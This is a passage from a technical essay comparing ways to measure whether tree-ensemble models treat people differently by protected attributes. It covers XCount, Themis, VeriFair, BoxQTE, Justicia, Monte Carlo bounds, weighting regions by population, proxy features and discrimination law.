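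Ki and Guntuboyina point out that the L1 penalty depends on the total height of the jumps in the score, which makes the result even less surprising. A jump of 1 at some threshold adds the same penalty whether one tree makes the whole jump or ten trees each make a tenth of it. At d = 1, XCount counts the regions next to jumps higher than G, so penalizing jumps should reduce its count almost by design.

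The performance measures can't rule out shrinkage either. Accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score depend only on which side of the cut-off each score lies, and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score shrank by a fifth towards a cut-off of zero, all five measures would stay the same, but gaps between 0.5 and 0.625 would no longer be counted.

Accuracy is also a weak test because a model that always predicted "no" would be about 84% accurate. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 16% of the people in the test data were high earners. And if performance on the test data doesn't change with α, it shows no sign of overfitting that the count could detect.

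A fall caused by shrinkage would therefore matter more to an insurer that sets premiums from the score than to a lender that only approves or refuses loans.

The team could test the explanation with a few more counts on the same 24 models. They could set G in proportion to the spread of each model's scores, which would cancel out uniform shrinkage, or count the regions where the decision flips. Training new models with different values of γ would test the idea about simpler trees more directly.

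## When does plain sampling do as well?

Plain sampling does as well as XCount unless violations are very rare. This Monte Carlo method draws regions at random, runs the model to check whether each one is violating, and reports the share that are. If 1% of regions are violating, 90,000 draws estimate the share to within a tenth of its true value at 90% confidence, which takes a fast program about a second. If the share is 4 in 100 billion, the same precision takes more than 22 trillion draws. The counting methods are useful for violations that rare, and for proving that a model has none.

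Only some of the tools that draw test inputs measure a rate. Estimators, such as Themis, draw inputs without steering towards violations and report the share that are discriminatory instances. Generators collect as many discriminatory instances as they can, and we can't tell from the number collected how common such instances are.

### Two estimators

Themis stores every result, so it never runs the model twice on the same input. Galhotra and colleagues used it to test 20 systems that learn from the Adult and German credit data. One was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender. Its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 0.52 percentage points, but changing only a person's gender changed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs.

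The same results show how sampling error can obscure small differences. Galhotra and colleagues prove that, over all possible inputs, the group gap cannot exceed the causal discrimination score. In seven entries of their results, the gap exceeds the score by up to 1.7 percentage points, most likely because of sampling error.

Themis can also search for all sets of attributes whose causal discrimination score reaches a chosen limit. Adding an attribute to a set never lowers the score, so if sex alone reaches the limit, Themis skips every larger set that contains sex. With a limit of 75%, this cut the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average. The search used 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, for which about 660 draws per set are enough.

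*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VeriFair, which checks group measures, such as whether the approval rate for women is at least 85% of the rate for men. VeriFair draws applicants from a population model, which is a program that generates typical applicants, and runs the classifier on them until the answer is clear. The user chooses the probability of a wrong answer, and even very small values take little computation. For one neural network, lowering this probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion only doubled the number of samples, from 14,000 to 28,000.

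Both tools only need to run the model, so a larger model takes longer per draw but doesn't need more draws. VeriFair needs more draws the closer a model is to the limit. With the same population model, it needed about 200,000 draws for a decision tree with 44 nodes and 2.5 million for one with 14 nodes. If a model is exactly at the limit, VeriFair never stops. Bastani and colleagues tested this on their neural network by moving the limit towards the network's true ratio. When they allowed a shortfall of 40% between the groups, VeriFair took 84 hours. At 41%, almost exactly the true shortfall, it had no answer after 96 hours.

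Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020) object in *Justicia* that VeriFair scales poorly with input size and cannot handle combinations of protected attributes. VeriFair is indeed inefficient for small groups, because it finds their members by generating people at random and discarding everyone else. It discarded about 80% of the people it generated in its tests on decision trees, and it would discard 99% for a group that makes up 1% of the population. Measuring causal discrimination avoids this problem because the tester sets the protected attributes directly. Bastani and colleagues note that VeriFair would also work for Galhotra and colleagues' measures.

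### How many draws are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of draws that is sufficient for any true rate:

draws = ln(2/δ) / (2 × margin²)

With plain sampling, about 15,000 samples are enough for a margin of 0.01 and δ = 0.1, however many regions the model has. Themis's formula gives at most 6,800 for the same margin and confidence because it relies on the normal approximation.

A margin of one percentage point is fine if the rate is 30%, but it is twice as large as a rate of 0.5%. The precision relative to the rate depends on the number of hits, meaning draws that turn out to be violating. A standard bound, similar to the Poisson bound in XCount's proof, gives

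draws = 3 × ln(2/δ) / (ε² × p)

where p is the violating share. At ε = δ = 0.1 this comes to about 900/p, so the sampler needs about 900 hits. The times below assume 100,000 draws per second:

| Violating share | Draws for a 10% relative error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1% | 90,000 | 1 second |
| 0.04% | 2.25 million | 23 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 900 million | 2.5 hours |
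| 4 in 100 billion | 22.5 trillion | 7 years |

The bound is cautious. By the normal approximation, 270 hits are enough, which would cut every entry by about 70%.

The assumed speed is plausible for a well-written program on one processor core. For an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6, with one protected attribute and d = 1, each draw needs at most three scores (for the region and its two neighbours), or 1,800 threshold tests. But a slow program can lose most of this speed. When Bastani and colleagues translated one of their small decision trees from Python into C++, VeriFair's running time fell from 190 seconds to 0.58 seconds.

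The number of draws needed depends on p, which is not known in advance. The sampler can therefore keep drawing until it has a fixed number of hits, as Burkhardt and colleagues' counter does, stopping at 607.

Stopping as soon as the margin looks small enough is riskier than fixing the number of draws in advance, because each check could wrongly suggest that the estimate is accurate enough. The failure probabilities can add up, as they do when an auditor makes several counts. VeriFair therefore uses an inequality that stays valid however often it checks. For a margin of one percentage point at 90% confidence, this inequality requires about 59,000 draws instead of 15,000.

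### What a run without hits can show

If the violating share is p, the probability that n draws produce no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a sampler makes n draws without a hit, the share is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, 299 draws without a hit show that the share is below 1%, and a million show that it is below about 3 in a million. No number of draws can prove that the share is zero unless the sampler covers every region.

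When there are no hits, the formula in Themis's stopping rule gives a margin of error of zero, so the printed algorithm stops as soon as it has made its minimum number of draws and returns a score of 0. The pseudocode doesn't specify the minimum. If it were 100, a model with a true share of 1% would get a score of 0 in more than a third of runs. Themis could avoid this by reporting an upper limit of 3/n when n draws produce no hits.

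### Sampling regions

XCount's count corresponds to a share of regions, which a sampler can estimate directly. For each feature, the sampler picks one interval uniformly at random. In the earlier example with ten features and ten intervals each, this makes all ten billion regions equally likely. The sampler never generates impossible codes, so it doesn't need an ordering constraint. For a one-hot feature, the sampler picks one category and sets the columns to match.

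The sampler then scores the region and its possible partners, and checks whether any gap exceeds G. Multiplying the share of sampled regions with such a gap by the total number of regions gives an estimate of C(S, d, G). To estimate the violating volume instead, the sampler draws each feature's value uniformly from its range.

Plain sampling is enough to test the hypothetical 1% limit that Naik and colleagues use to illustrate XCount's guarantee. For a share close to 1%, 90,000 draws give the 10% precision that the earlier accept/reject rule requires. Far fewer draws are enough when the share is well away from the limit. For example, a model with no hits in 299 draws passes at 95% confidence, and a model with 50 hits in 1,000 draws clearly fails.

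Sampling also works well with several protected attributes. The earlier example with age, sex and race has 610 settings, and XCount must process 371,490 pairs of them when there is no limit on d. For each draw, a sampler scores all 610 settings and compares the drawn region's score with the highest and lowest. At 300,000 scores per second, as before, 90,000 draws take about three minutes.

The sampler runs the original model, so it doesn't need rounded leaf values or a translation into clauses or diagrams. This means it could serve as an independent check on XCount. Naik and colleagues had exact counts for fewer than half of XCount's finished results. For any of the others with a violating share of at least 1%, 90,000 draws would easily reveal a factor-of-two error.

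But much smaller shares can arise easily. Suppose the gap exceeds G only if five trees each reach one particular leaf, and each tree does so in an eighth of the regions, independently of the others. The share is then 1 in 8⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. If ten trees must each reach a particular leaf, the share is about 1 in a billion.

XCount can handle such cases because its sampling error depends on the number of violating regions, not their share. A model with 10¹⁷ regions might have four million violating ones, or 4 in 100 billion. If the decision diagrams fit into memory, XCount's estimate would have a standard error below 2%, the same as if those four million regions made up half the grid.

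The crossover point depends on the time available. At 100,000 draws per second, the half hour that Naik and colleagues allowed for each count gives 180 million draws, enough to estimate shares down to about 5 in a million. XCount finished about half of its benchmark within that limit. Naik and colleagues didn't compare it with Monte Carlo sampling or report the violating shares, so it is unclear how many of the 3,194 counts a sampler could have estimated. If most of the shares were above 5 in a million, sampling would have finished more of the benchmark than XCount did.

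### Why a generator's tally is not a rate

Generators steer their search towards violations. AEQUITAS, an early example, draws random inputs until it finds discriminatory instances, then searches near them. According to Zhao and colleagues, SG and AFT train a single decision tree to imitate the model and take their test inputs from that tree. ExpGA uses explanations of the model's decisions to guide a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising inputs.

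Steering the search toward violations finds more of them, but the total then depends on how the search works. Suppose a generator reaches one region of violations and collects 10,000 instances there. The total is 10,000 whether the region covers 5% of the input space or 0.005%, and whether or not other such regions exist. Turning the total into a rate requires knowing how likely the search was to pick each input and weighting the instances accordingly.

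Zhao and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem well. They ran AFT, ExpGA, SG and Themis for an hour each on models for which BoxQTE had computed the exact violating share. The last four columns give the number of discriminatory instances that each tool found:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Violating share | AFT | ExpGA | SG | Themis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank, age | 8.17% | 155,892 | 6,942 | 1,744 | 2,257 |
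| German credit, gender | 2.19% | 142,362 | 45,311 | 649 | 2,455 |
| Adult, age | 0.36% | 94,328 | 6,801 | 309 | 91 |
| LSAC, race | 0.09% | 0 | 18,481 | 0 | 75 |
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 66 | 1,930 | 29 | 12 |

(Zhao and colleagues label the LSAC row "age" here, but the protected attributes they name for LSAC are gender and race, and BoxQTE's running time in this row is the one they give elsewhere for race.)

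ExpGA found more than twice as many violating instances in the LSAC model as in the bank model, although the LSAC model's violating share is about 90 times smaller. AFT and SG found none in the LSAC model, so a generator finding no violations is poor evidence that a model is fair.

Dividing Themis's tally by the number of draws would give a rate. Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of draws, but one can estimate it from their exact shares. If Themis drew inputs evenly from the same space, 2,257 hits at a rate of 8.17% imply about 28,000 draws in the hour, or eight per second. The same calculation gives about 112,000 draws for gender in the German credit model. The difference makes sense because Themis has far fewer alternative values to try for gender than for age.

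Even at this slow pace, an hour of sampling would have estimated the bank model's share to within about 4% of its true value, at 95% confidence. If a margin of one percentage point were enough, Themis could have stopped after about six minutes. For age in the German credit model, 12 hits would have narrowed the share only to between about 0.02% and 0.07%.

### What BoxQTE's win over the generators shows

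BoxQTE took part in the same experiment. It first computed the violating boxes and then drew a million inputs from them. This took 50 seconds on average over ten settings, compared with the hour that each of the other tools had:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Fairness measure | BoxQTE's instances | BoxQTE's time | Most instances from another tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank, age | 0.9183 | 1,000,000 | 106 s | 155,892 (AFT) |
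| German credit, age | 0.9996 | 999,987 | 32 s | 1,930 (ExpGA) |

On average, BoxQTE found 12 times as many instances as AFT and 654 times as many as Themis. It is clearly the better tool for a developer who has the trees and wants examples of unfair decisions.

The exact ratios mean little, though. Zhao and colleagues chose to draw a million inputs, and once BoxQTE has found the violating boxes, drawing another million takes less than five seconds. The hour was a fixed time limit, so it doesn't show how long the other tools needed to find a useful number of instances. BoxQTE also reads the trees, while the other tools use only the model's decisions. Zhao and colleagues knew of no other testing tool for tree ensembles that reads the trees, so they had no closer comparison.

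BoxQTE's tally isn't a rate either. It is almost the same for age in the bank and German credit models, although the violating shares differ by a factor of about 200. The rate comes from the volumes of the boxes, and the generators aren't designed to measure it. Outperforming them therefore doesn't show that BoxQTE is a good way to measure how often a model depends on a protected attribute.

A fairer test of plain sampling would use a fast Monte Carlo program that reports a rate. Themis samples at random, but Zhao and colleagues scored it by the number of instances it found.

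A rough calculation suggests that whether plain sampling does as well depends on the model. For age in the bank model, about 11,000 draws are enough for a 10% relative error at 90% confidence. If each draw requires scoring 50 age intervals, this takes about two seconds at 300,000 scores per second. BoxQTE took 102 seconds, though its answer was exact. For age in the German credit model, the sampler would need 2.25 million draws, or about six minutes at the same speed. It might be several times faster in practice, because these models have only 50 trees of depth 3. But BoxQTE got the exact answer in 27 seconds, so enumeration is probably faster for that model.

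In the three settings where changing the protected attribute never flips a decision, BoxQTE proved this almost immediately. The other tools searched for an hour without finding a flip, and searching longer could not have proved that none exists.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest using BoxQTE on models that are not tree ensembles. AFT's single decision tree often imitates a complex model poorly, and a tree ensemble could imitate it better. BoxQTE could then find the imitation's violating boxes. A tester would still have to check the resulting inputs on the original model, and the violating share would describe only the imitation.

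### Choosing a method

Sampling is a sensible first step because it is easy to program and quick to run. A few hundred hits are enough to estimate the share accurately for most purposes. If there are few hits or none, and the difference between rare and absent matters, a method that analyzes the trees directly is worth the extra effort.

| | Exact counting | BoxQTE | Hashing (ApproxMC) | XCount | Monte Carlo |
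| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | the trees | the trees | the trees | the trees | running the model, plus the thresholds to draw regions evenly |
| Type of error | none, apart from rounded leaf values | absolute; the bounds always hold | relative, with probability 1 − δ | relative, with probability 1 − δ | absolute for a fixed number of draws; relative for a fixed number of hits |
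| Rare violations | no harder to measure than common ones | bounds are too wide until the search is almost complete | measured with the same relative precision | measured with the same relative precision, but the printed version is unreliable for counts below about 270 | about 900/p draws for a 10% error |
| Proof of zero | yes, for the rounded model | yes, if it finishes | yes, for the rounded model, if the solver finishes | only if every subproblem's BDD has no solutions; an estimate of zero is not enough | no, only an upper limit of about 3/n |
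| Growth of cost | can be exponential in the size of the ensemble | with the number of pairs of boxes, which can be exponential | with the difficulty of the solver's searches and roughly with 1/ε² | with the number of pairs of settings and the size of each diagram, which can be exponential | in proportion to the number of trees, their depth, the settings to compare and 1/p |

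## Does the count say how many people are affected?

The count doesn't measure how many people are affected, because XCount gives every region the same weight, whether it contains thousands of applicants or none. Converting the count to a number of people requires an estimate of how many people are in each violating region. A lender with good records can instead take each real applicant, change only the protected attribute, and check whether the score moves by more than G.

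### Crowded and empty regions

Suppose a lender's model has 1,000 regions, and 10,000 people apply for loans:

| Type of region | Regions | Applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| crowded | 10 | 3,000 |
| ordinary | 690 | 6,900 |
| sparse | 300 | 100 |

One model could violate in all the crowded regions, which are 1% of regions but hold 30% of applicants, while another violates in all the sparse regions, which are 30% of regions but hold only 1% of applicants. Under the hypothetical 1% limit from earlier, the first model would pass and the second would fail, although the first affects 30 times as many people. At least 200 of the sparse regions contain no applicants.

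Even a count of people includes those who benefit. Suppose the crowded regions contain 2,400 men and 600 women, and the model gives the women lower scores than otherwise identical men. All 3,000 people are in violating regions, but only the 600 women would have a higher score if their sex were different.

Differences this large also occur in practice. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* gives upper bounds on how often changing a person's sex can change a random forest's prediction. It compares records held back from training with 100,000 random inputs:

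| Dataset | Trees | Depth | Real records | Random inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 5 | 5 | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Adult | 13 | 5 | 1.4% | 33.0% |
| German credit | 5 | 5 | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Health | 13 | 6 | 2.0% | 25.9% |

For the smaller Adult model, the bound is over 100 times higher for random inputs than for real people. For German credit it is only 1.5 times higher, so there is no standard factor for converting one into the other. The two columns even rank the Adult models differently. The larger model looks slightly better on random inputs, but its bound for real people is almost five times as high. (Random inputs measure a share of the input space, which differs from a share of regions, but both ignore where people are.)

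### Comparing models on a common grid

Because retraining moves the thresholds, Naik and colleagues compared models on a common grid in their regularisation study. However, the result still depends on which models are compared. Suppose model A depends on sex only for incomes below 300, and model B only for incomes of 300 or more. If 300 is the only income threshold, the two models have equal counts. Adding a third model with nine more thresholds above 300 divides B's violating area into ten income intervals, so B's count becomes ten times A's, although neither model has changed.

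Counting people avoids this problem. Splitting a region divides its people among the parts, so the total stays the same however fine the grid is. But a finer grid still shrinks the age steps that d = 1 allows.

### Weighting the regions

The share of people in violating regions is

affected share = sum of P(b) over all violating regions b

where P(b) is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant falls into region b. Adding up such weights is called weighted model counting. Ordinary counting is the special case in which every region has the same weight.

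The simplest weights treat the features as independent. If 30% of applicants are in one income interval and 20% are in one savings interval, the combination gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

Tests on the same feature need more care, because "income below 300" and "income below 600" are not independent. Suppose 50% of applicants earn less than 300, 30% earn from 300 up to 600, and 20% earn 600 or more. A program can start with a weight of 0.5, multiply it by 0.3/0.5 if income is not below 300, and again by 0.2/0.3 if income is not below 600. This gives the three intervals the correct weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ordering constraint still has to exclude impossible codes, and an interval with no data needs a small positive weight so that the program never divides by zero.

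Weighting the regions adds little work to counting a BDD's solutions if the features are independent. XCount would need a few more changes, because the two regions that each solution represents can have different weights. The program would also have to draw regions in proportion to their weights. Its sampling rate would have to start far above 1, since the weights of all regions add up to 1. The error analysis should still hold, because it requires only that the size of the store follow a Poisson distribution. Naik and colleagues count regions without weights, so this version of XCount is untested.

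The main difficulty is finding good weights. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women, and 40% of all the people are listed as "husband". Treating these features as independent gives female husbands a weight of 20%, when the true share is close to zero. If the model's violations are concentrated among female husbands, the weighted count could be badly wrong.

A Bayesian network can reduce such errors by giving the probabilities for each feature conditional on a few others, such as marital status conditional on sex and age. But someone has to choose which features to link and estimate the probabilities, and the extra links can make the decision diagrams much larger. An (ε, δ) guarantee would cover only the error from counting, not mistakes in the distribution.

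Testing real records avoids this difficulty because they already contain the links between features. With age, sex and race protected, the earlier example has 610 settings. Scoring 10,000 applicants under every setting takes about 20 seconds at 300,000 scores per second. If 1% of the applicants are affected, the 95% interval for the wider population runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, provided the records are a representative sample.

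Records give less reliable estimates for small groups. If they include only 50 people from some minority and none of them is affected, the true share in that group could still be about 6%. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* makes a similar argument for checking all possible inputs: fairness matters especially for minorities, and representative data on them may be hard to collect. A region count includes regions even if few people are in them. An auditor could therefore report the affected share separately for each group and use a region count or a search to look for problems the records miss.

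### Searching near the data

Varshney and colleagues' program still looks for a single violating pair, but they developed two ways to direct the search toward pairs that resemble the training data.

One method assigns each input a probability by multiplying the shares of training records that fall into its intervals, as in the simple weighting above. The program then searches for the pair with the highest product of probabilities. Solvers of this type can only maximise sums, so the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them. This method assumes that the features are independent.

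The other method looks for combinations of feature ranges that contain no training records and forbids the search from using them. For example, if no one under 20 in the data has a doctorate, neither input may be a 19-year-old with a doctorate. This doesn't assume independence, but each rule has at most three comparisons, and the program uses at most 1,500 rules. A single mislabelled record can also keep a combination from being forbidden.

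The team measured how far each result was from the nearest training record, ignoring the protected feature. The average distance was 0.57 for an ordinary search, 0.31 with the empty combinations, 0.26 with the probabilities, and 0.17 with both. The combined method beat the ordinary search in about 86% of cases.

In the Adult data, an ordinary search for a decision that depends on sex returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has large capital gains and losses. The data-aware search returned a more realistic example, a 46-year-old craft worker who works 50 hours a week and has no capital gains or losses. But when this person's sex is changed from male to female, the relationship field still says "husband", so being close to the data on most features doesn't guarantee that a person is possible.

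This search can't estimate how many people are affected either, because it returns only one pair. It is more useful for checking whether any violations occur near real cases. The empty combinations could also help with counting, because a program could exclude them from XCount's BDDs and count only the remaining regions. That would leave out many unrealistic inputs, but every remaining region would still count once, and the extra rules could make the BDDs larger.

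### Verifiers that compare groups

Some verifiers weight people by design, but they measure groups' approval rates, which also depend on differences in income, savings and so on.

FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, takes a classifier and a small program that describes the population, including any dependence between features. It calculates each group's probability of approval by measuring parts of the input space, weighting each part by how common its inputs are in the population. VeriFair, described earlier, uses the same kind of population model but estimates the probabilities by sampling.

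Justicia, the verifier by Ghosh and colleagues, uses weighted counting. It turns the classifier into a logical formula, gives each non-protected variable a probability of being true, and adds up the probabilities of the solutions for each group. In their example, a decision tree selects people for health insurance based on fitness and income, without using age as an input. Fit people need an income of at least 0.29 on the paper's scale, and everyone else needs at least 0.69.

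The probability of selection is

P(fit) × P(income ≥ 0.29) + P(not fit) × P(income ≥ 0.69)

Among people under 40, these four probabilities are 0.82, 0.88, 0.18 and 0.01, so the tree selects 72% of them. Among people aged 40 or over, they are 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.18, so it selects 19% (the paper has 18%). But if Justicia uses the average probabilities for the whole population, it gets 43% for both groups.

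Justicia therefore needs separate probabilities for each group. Within a group, it still treats the non-protected variables as independent unless the user adds constraints between them. A faster version searches directly for the most and least favoured groups, but as printed it uses the same probabilities for everyone. In that form it detects only direct use of the protected attribute, so it would miss the difference in this example.

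Ghosh and colleagues report that FairSquare and VeriFair both gave a ratio of 0.99 between the two groups' selection rates in this example, when the true ratio is 0.26. One would expect a ratio close to 1 from a population model that leaves out the links between age, fitness and income, so the error may come from the population model and not from the verifiers' calculations.

Group measures also depend on how finely the population is divided. On the Adult data, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest fell from about 0.9 with five groups to about 0.3 with 40. Some of this drop is automatic, because a group's overall rate lies between the rates of its parts, so splitting a group can only lower the ratio or leave it unchanged. Estimates are also less certain for small groups.

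Ghosh and colleagues tested Justicia on single decision trees, logistic regression and logical rules. A boosted ensemble would require encoding the sum of many leaf values, which made the formulas so difficult for Ganak and ApproxMC. In 2022 the same three researchers published *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, which relaxes the independence assumption by using a Bayesian network to represent links between features. However, the method is for linear classifiers, not tree ensembles, and Naik and colleagues add that its counting ideas don't carry over to their problem.

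### When the protected attribute is not an input

If a model doesn't use the protected attribute as an input, XCount's count for that attribute is always zero. The trees have no thresholds on it, so there are no two settings to compare. The insurance tree therefore has a count of zero for age, despite the large gap between its selection rates.

Postcode can stand in for race in the same way, and gaps in job history can stand in for sex. A lender can therefore reduce the count to zero by deleting the protected column and retraining, while the gap between groups stays the same or grows.

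An auditor could put postcode in the set S and count how often it changes the score. The count would measure how much the model depends on postcode, but not how closely postcode tracks race or whether the lender has a good reason to use it. Income may be linked to race too, and few people would want a lender to ignore income. A group measure can detect the combined effect of all such features, but someone must judge separately which of them are acceptable.

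### Changing sex and nothing else

The "husband" example raises a more basic objection, which is that a person's sex can affect their education, job, working hours and income. If a woman had been a man, many of these might have been different. Changing only the sex field may therefore describe someone who could not exist, or someone very unlike the man she would have been. It also leaves out any disadvantage that reaches her through those features, which may be most of the disadvantage she faces.

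Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is meant to account for this. It uses a causal model to estimate how a person's other features would have changed if the protected attribute had been different, and compares the decisions for the two versions of the person. The result is only as accurate as the causal model, and data alone often can't show which model is right.

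An auditor can avoid some impossible combinations more simply by adding relationship to S and allowing only sensible changes, such as from a male husband to a female wife. If the data have a separate column for each relationship, this changes three threshold tests, for sex, "husband" and "wife", so the distance d must be at least 3. The program must also exclude other combinations that fit within that distance. But the count then measures the combined effect of sex and relationship, and the fix doesn't help with features like income, which have no obvious replacement value.

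The objection is strong if the count is meant to measure all the discrimination a woman faces, but much weaker if it is meant to detect direct use of the sex field. If two realistic inputs differ only in that field and get different scores, the model is using it. The lender can test this without a theory of how sex affects careers, and can remove the field if there is no good reason to include it. Violations that occur only for female husbands matter less because they affect almost nobody. Weighting by people or testing real records would largely filter them out.

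### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

The count is most relevant to direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Group measures are closer to indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US terms, which means using a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Neither match is exact. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so a positive count for age doesn't prove that a model is unlawful. British courts have also treated a rule that exactly tracks sex as direct discrimination, so a model that relies on "husband" instead of sex could raise the same legal problem even if its count is zero. In the US, the legal position on lending has been changing, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau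 proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the federal credit discrimination law.

The best-known numerical test is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines on hiring, which compares selection rates between groups. A rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb and not a fixed legal limit. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many credit-scoring and hiring systems as high-risk and requires providers to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of unequal treatment. The US guidelines, the AI Act and the Equality Act don't limit the share of regions, or of possible inputs, in which a protected attribute may change the outcome.
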